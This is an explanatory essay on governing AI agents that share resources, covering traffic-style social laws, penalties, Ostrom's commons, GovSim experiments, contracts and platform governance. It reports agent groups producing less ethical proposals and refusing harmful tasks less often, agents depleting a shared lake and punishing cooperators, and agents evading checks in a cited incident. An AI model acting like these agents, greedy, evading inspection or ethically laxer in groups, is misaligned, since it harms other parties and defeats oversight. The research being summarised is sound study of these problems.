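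The closest available evidence is discouraging. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single agents with groups of agents on consulting and software tasks. According to Großmann, the models had been trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of principles. On average, the groups did better on business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters also found the groups' proposals less ethical. Single agents refused harmful tasks more often, which explains only part of the gap, since the work they did produce was also less harmful.

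The difference seems to come from how the groups worked. One agent made a proposal, and others with different specialities improved it. In the software tasks, the conflict between profit and ethics usually emerged only as the work went on. In a task about detecting sepsis in intensive care, single agents prioritised minimising missed cases more than the groups did.

These agents all worked for one client and had only general principles, so the experiment doesn't show whether a specific instruction about peers would work. A fair test would give the instruction to some agents but not others and put both kinds on the same lake. It should include agents from several companies, because a specification applies only to its own developer's models, and considerate agents will have to share resources with inconsiderate ones.

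## What can enforce rules among peers when nobody is in charge?

A developer can set rules for its own models, but agents from several developers need shared rules. Somebody has to write those rules, and the agents need a reason to follow them. Drivers follow shared rules without taking orders from one another, and some of the early research on rules for agents was about traffic.

### Social laws

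Researchers at Stanford once planned to put about 100 mobile robots in a new building and let members of the department program them individually. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) argued that one person couldn't program them all, and that robots might have to negotiate at every step. They proposed adding social laws, restrictions that designers fix in advance for every agent. A good social law rules out some actions but leaves each agent able to reach its goals, whatever the others do within the law.

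Their simplest traffic law gives a direction for every square of a grid. On a grid of four by four, it looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 4 (top)** | ↓ | ← | ← | ← |
| **Row 3** | → | → | ↓ | ↑ |
| **Row 2** | ↓ | ← | ← | ↑ |
| **Row 1** | → | → | → | ↑ |

Every robot moves one square at each step. The arrows make a single loop through all 16 squares, and no two of them point to the same square. Robots that start on different squares therefore never collide, even if they can't detect one another, and each can reach any square within 15 steps. The drawback is that some short trips become long detours. For example, a robot in row 3, column 3 needs all 15 steps to reach the square on its left.

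Under a looser law, a large grid has a network of one-way streets, and the robot that reaches a junction first has priority. Robots choose their own routes, but they must be able to detect their immediate neighbours. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take $t$ steps on an empty grid of $n$ by $n$ squares takes about $t + 2n$. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, a trip of 1,000 steps would take roughly 3,000, whereas under the first law it could take almost a million.

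A stricter law makes the other agents easier to predict but leaves each agent with fewer moves. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a law with the right balance is NP-complete in general, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Designers need to find a law only once, though, so the search can be slow.

These guarantees hold only if every programmer follows the rules. A convention such as keeping right needs little outside enforcement, but a rule that peers limit their use of a shared lake does need it.

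### Blocking a breach or punishing it

A group can enforce a rule by making it impossible to break or by punishing agents that break it. If agent A must stop using a server at three o'clock, the server can disconnect A at that time, or the group can fine A for every minute it stays late. Researchers call the first approach regimentation, and often reserve the word "norm" for rules that agents are able to break.

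Blocking violations works well where somebody controls what an agent would need to break the rule, because nobody has to catch the offender or collect a fine. But it also rules out sensible exceptions. If A needs five more minutes to complete a ten-hour job and B can wait, a strict cut-off destroys nearly ten hours of work. With a small fine instead, A could have paid it and finished the job.

As with A's deposit, the penalty for a breach has to outweigh the gain, and by more if some breaches go unnoticed. Let $g$ be that gain, $q$ the chance of detection and $F$ the penalty. Obeying is worth 0 and breaking the rule is worth $g - qF$ on average, so an agent that cares only about its average payoff will obey if

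$$qF > g.$$

Suppose a boat can gain 2 tonnes of fish in a season by taking more than its share, and an inspector checks one boat in five. To deter this, the penalty must exceed 2/0.2, or 10 tonnes. If the inspector checks half of the boats, the penalty need only exceed 4 tonnes. If the inspector also takes back the extra catch, the boat's expected gain from overfishing is $(1-q)g - qF$, where $q$ is the chance of inspection, $g$ is the extra catch and $F$ is the penalty. With one check in five, the penalty must then exceed 8 tonnes.

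Heavy penalties can replace frequent inspection only if owners can pay them. An owner with only 5 tonnes of fish can't pay a penalty of 10, so the inspector would have to catch at least 40 per cent of breaches to deter that owner. Heavy penalties also do more harm when the inspector makes a mistake. If the inspector wrongly penalises an honest boat with probability $e$, the condition for deterrence becomes $(q - e)F > g$. With $e = 0.05$, the penalty must exceed 13.3 tonnes, and honest boats lose an average of 0.67 tonnes a season.

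Agents may also respond to a higher chance of being caught by looking for a way around the check, as hundreds did in the Hugging Face incident.

### Who pays for punishing

Peers who enforce rules must spend their own time or money on inspecting and punishing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each in every round of an experiment reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. An agent could keep its tokens or contribute them to a pool, which grew by 60 per cent and was split equally. Each round, the agents chose between a group without sanctions and one in which a member could spend 1 token to make another member lose 3, or spend 1 to give another member 1.

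Suppose all seven agents join the group with sanctions and one contributes nothing. Contributing its 20 tokens would have returned 20 × 1.6/7, or about 4.6, to the free rider, so it gains 15.4 by keeping them. Each punishment token takes away 3, so the others need six to wipe out that gain. If the free rider then contributes everything in the next round, each of the others gets 4.6 tokens more. If one agent pays for all six punishment tokens, it spends 6 to gain 4.6 in that round. If the six others pay 1 token each, they all come out ahead, but each would prefer another agent to pay its share.

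Punishing is therefore a cooperation problem too. Economists call an agent that always contributes but never punishes a second-order free rider, because it benefits from order without sharing the burden of enforcing it.

People often enforce rules even when they have to pay to do so. In a 2006 experiment, participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the experiment for language models, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens but gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. Another reasoning model, o3-mini at medium reasoning effort, always joined the group that allowed sanctions but contributed just 11.1, so joining that group did not guarantee cooperation. At high effort, in a single run, o3-mini used almost as many punishments as rewards and earned 37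 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if all the agents had contributed nothing and punished nobody.

Agents may also punish the wrong peers. In the simulations in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents that contributed more were punished more. The models that showed this pattern most strongly already did so in the first round, so revenge doesn't explain it. Allowing punishment did not raise cooperation at any scale tested. Designers who let agents fine one another should therefore check who gets fined before relying on the fines.

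### Commons that people govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many groups had enforced rules among themselves without a ruler. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she described fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for decades or centuries. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved to the next spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. If a fisher took somebody else's spot, the person whose turn it was quickly found out. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an official who caught someone putting too many cows on the common pasture kept half of the fine.

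Both arrangements give someone a private reason to enforce the rule. The Alanya system also makes detection nearly certain, so a small penalty can be enough. Ostrom found that the first fine in long-lasting commons was often tiny, and that fines rose for repeat offenders.

Elinor Ostrom drew eight principles from her case studies of commons. In the successful ones, it was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and most users could take part in changing them. The monitors were users or answered to the users, penalties started small, and disputes could be settled without much effort or expense. Governments let the users organise themselves, and larger systems had several layers of organisation.

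Most of the resource users Elinor Ostrom studied lived near each other and expected their children to live there too. Agents can leave in a second or return under a new name, so even her principle that membership be clearly defined is hard to satisfy. But an agent waiting for a server is in much the same position as a fisher waiting for a spot, and it can report with almost no effort that the agent ahead of it finished late.

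### Language models that share a lake

Agents without formal sanctions did badly at first. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for twelve months. In one version, they fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each agent chooses its catch privately, everyone then sees the catches and discusses them, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. The five can safely take 10 tonnes each from a full lake.

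GPT-4o, the best of fifteen models, kept the resource going for the full year in 53.3 per cent of runs. The smaller models usually exhausted it within a month or two. When the researchers added a greedy newcomer to a settled group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent. In the successful runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. All these models are now old, but later tests of formal rules were based on the simulation.

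*Restitution Over Deterrence* reports a harsher version, in which one greedy outsider empties the lake within two or three rounds and social pressure doesn't help. When the agents could return an offender's catch to the lake by majority vote, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. This remedy suits a commons because it takes away the offender's gain and repairs the damage. It also avoids the usual problem of who will bear the burden of enforcement, since agents give up nothing by voting. But everyone in the simulation can see who took too much, and the fish are still there to put back.

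In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections. Candidates proposed a policy for the next round, the other agents voted, and the winner led the discussion and reported what each agent had caught. The leader couldn't force anyone to follow the policy. With elected leaders, the group's total catch rose by 55.4 per cent and its survival time by 128.6 per cent. Some of the increase may have little to do with voting, because several candidates were instructed to care about the group, while the ordinary agents had neutral instructions.

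Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents write binding laws. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to survive. Any agent could propose a law as a short computer program that limited catches, imposed fines, moved fish between accounts or removed a member. The agents saw a preview of the law's effects and then voted. If a majority approved the law, it ran automatically in every later round.

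When the lake could feed everyone, groups with laws got through all twelve rounds without starvation in 75 per cent of 40 runs, compared with 52.5 per cent for groups without laws. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, 2.5 per cent of the groups with laws succeeded, and none of the groups without laws did.

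The agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, but they passed only 1.6 per cent of the proposals whose preview named the member to be removed. Rehm then asked eight models to vote on different versions of one such law. They approved it on 8 per cent of ballots when the preview named the member, and on 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. So the agents were much more willing to pass a harsh rule before they knew whom it would affect.

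A common fund of 100 units raised the success rate under scarcity to 27.5 per cent, mostly because the groups shared it out and did not need to remove anyone. Majority voting therefore seems to work better for rules that impose a small loss on everyone than for rules that ruin one member. Agents with different owners would probably find it even harder to pass a rule that ruins one of them.

### Contracts and mediators

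Agents can agree in advance on payments that make cheating unprofitable, rather than punish it afterwards. Suppose two agents each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They sign a contract that requires an agent that cheats alone to pay the other 2. Cheating when the other cooperates now yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating when the other cheats yields 2 instead of 0. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

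*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other arrangements in four games of this kind, using six models. The agents proposed the contracts and voted on them. In another arrangement, they could let a mediator decide for them according to a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone else had also used the mediator. The study also simulated users who gradually switched to the models that earned more. In the table, 0 per cent is what the agents would earn if they all cheated, and 100 per cent is what they would earn if they all cooperated.

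| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, with records of their past behaviour | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Same partner each round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In Willis and colleagues' simulation, users who copied whoever earned most pushed everyone towards greed. Here the same copying led to cooperation because the rules made cheating unprofitable. Good rules may therefore matter more than good intentions once owners can choose their agents freely. But the software that ran these games detected every breach and moved every payment at no cost to anyone, and outside a simulation somebody has to do that work.

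### What a group needs from outside

Suppose agent A promises to pay agent B's principal $200 if A runs late, then runs late and doesn't pay. B's principal has to find out whom A acts for, prove what A agreed to and did, take the dispute to someone with the authority to decide it, and collect the money. A and B can't do all of this by themselves.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems for these jobs. One would link an agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. B's principal would then know whom to ask for compensation if A caused harm, though the link wouldn't make A trustworthy. Other systems would collect reports of incidents, hold agents to their commitments, or undo what an agent has done. Undoing works for a bank transfer or a booking but not for a leaked password. A record is also weak evidence if only A's own principal keeps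 it.

Under current law, a person or a company is responsible for what a program does, never the program itself. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets two programs make a binding contract even if no person has looked at the terms. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice its chatbot gave a passenger, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

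Mistakes are harder for courts to resolve. In 2020 Singapore's highest court considered trades in which programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. It let the trades stand, after asking what the programmer had known when he wrote the software. That question makes sense for a program that always responds to the same input in the same way. But a language-model agent can agree to terms that neither its developer nor its principal foresaw, and the law on such deals is much less settled.

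Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?* that even clear rules about single deals don't cover the standard terms that emerge from thousands of them. Each principal authorises its own agent's bargains, but nobody authorises those terms. If all booking agents come to demand a large deposit, for example, people without savings can no longer book and have no one to hold responsible.

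Courts are also slow. Baronchelli recalls the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. When agents can do damage that fast, a system has to be able to stop them first and decide who was at fault later.

How much of this a company can arrange for itself depends on who else is involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

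| Situation | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | A company's own claims-processing system | The organisation |
| Several organisations accept common rules | A shared marketplace | The organisations together, under those rules |
| No central authority | Agents that meet on the open internet | Whatever public systems and collective arrangements exist |

They warn that controls that are enough inside one company don't carry over to the other two situations. They don't cover cases where a human principal breaks the agreed rules, which is when a group most needs a court.

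Another proposal is to limit the damage that agents' markets can do to everyone else. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, also from 2025, Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without intervention, such markets will arise by accident and their effects will spread easily into the human economy. They also suggest giving every user's agent the same starting budget in auctions for scarce resources. This would help poorer users, but a stronger model could still get better terms, as it did in Anthropic's Project Deal.

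### A few platforms or several authorities?

A large platform could provide most of what enforcement requires. It can identify its users, record every message and disconnect an agent within seconds. It can also pay for this out of its fees, so no agent has to bear the cost of punishing another. And if one company's rules apply to everybody, an agent doesn't have to learn a new set for each partner.

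The case for common rules is strong, whoever writes them. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, call for shared behavioural norms for agents and warn that fragmented efforts will fail. They noted that no existing framework required AI laboratories to test how their agents behave with other laboratories' agents, or even made such tests possible. But they want industry, governments and civil society to act together, so their argument does not support leaving the rules to a few companies.

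A platform has its own interests, since it may earn a fee on every deal, including bad ones, or sell products that compete with its users'. Leaving is difficult if everyone an agent wants to trade with is on the same platform. Baronchelli expects several platforms to each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers an arrangement like the one in financial markets, where different institutions hold different powers. For instance, an exchange can halt trading, a regulator can investigate, and a court can decide who pays.

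Dividing power also has drawbacks. Each body may leave an expensive investigation to the others, just as agents leave punishment to each other. Companies may also move to wherever the rules are weakest. But concentrating power doesn't guarantee good rules. In Rehm's simulation of scarcity, groups in which one agent could pass laws alone succeeded in 15 per cent of runs. Their success rate was higher than that of groups using majority voting, though the difference could be due to chance, and lower than that of voting groups with a common fund.

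A platform can stop harm quickly but is badly placed to judge complaints about itself. So it could have the power to suspend an agent at once, as long as the agent's principal can appeal to someone outside the company. The platform's rules would also have to comply with higher ones, such as competition law. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) presents software that tests whether a lower set of rules can break a higher one and looks for the smallest changes that would fix the conflict.

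### Are agents under a platform's rules still peers?

Agents under a platform's rules, like those that share a scheduler, remain peers in the decisions the rules leave open. Stricter rules leave fewer of these decisions. Robots can still choose their routes under the looser traffic law, but the strict one fixes every move and leaves them nothing to settle as peers.

Whether agents are peers also depends on whether the rule-maker takes part. Faulkner and colleagues' elected leaders could only persuade, so the other agents remained their peers. An agent that can pass laws alone is a ruler, and so is the agent in the simulation *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) that has the right to take everything left in the shared pool. A platform that runs its own agents in its own market can give itself the same kind of advantage, for example by serving its own agents' requests first. Other companies'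 agents would still be one another's peers, but they would be peers of the platform's agents only if someone outside could stop the platform from favouring its own.
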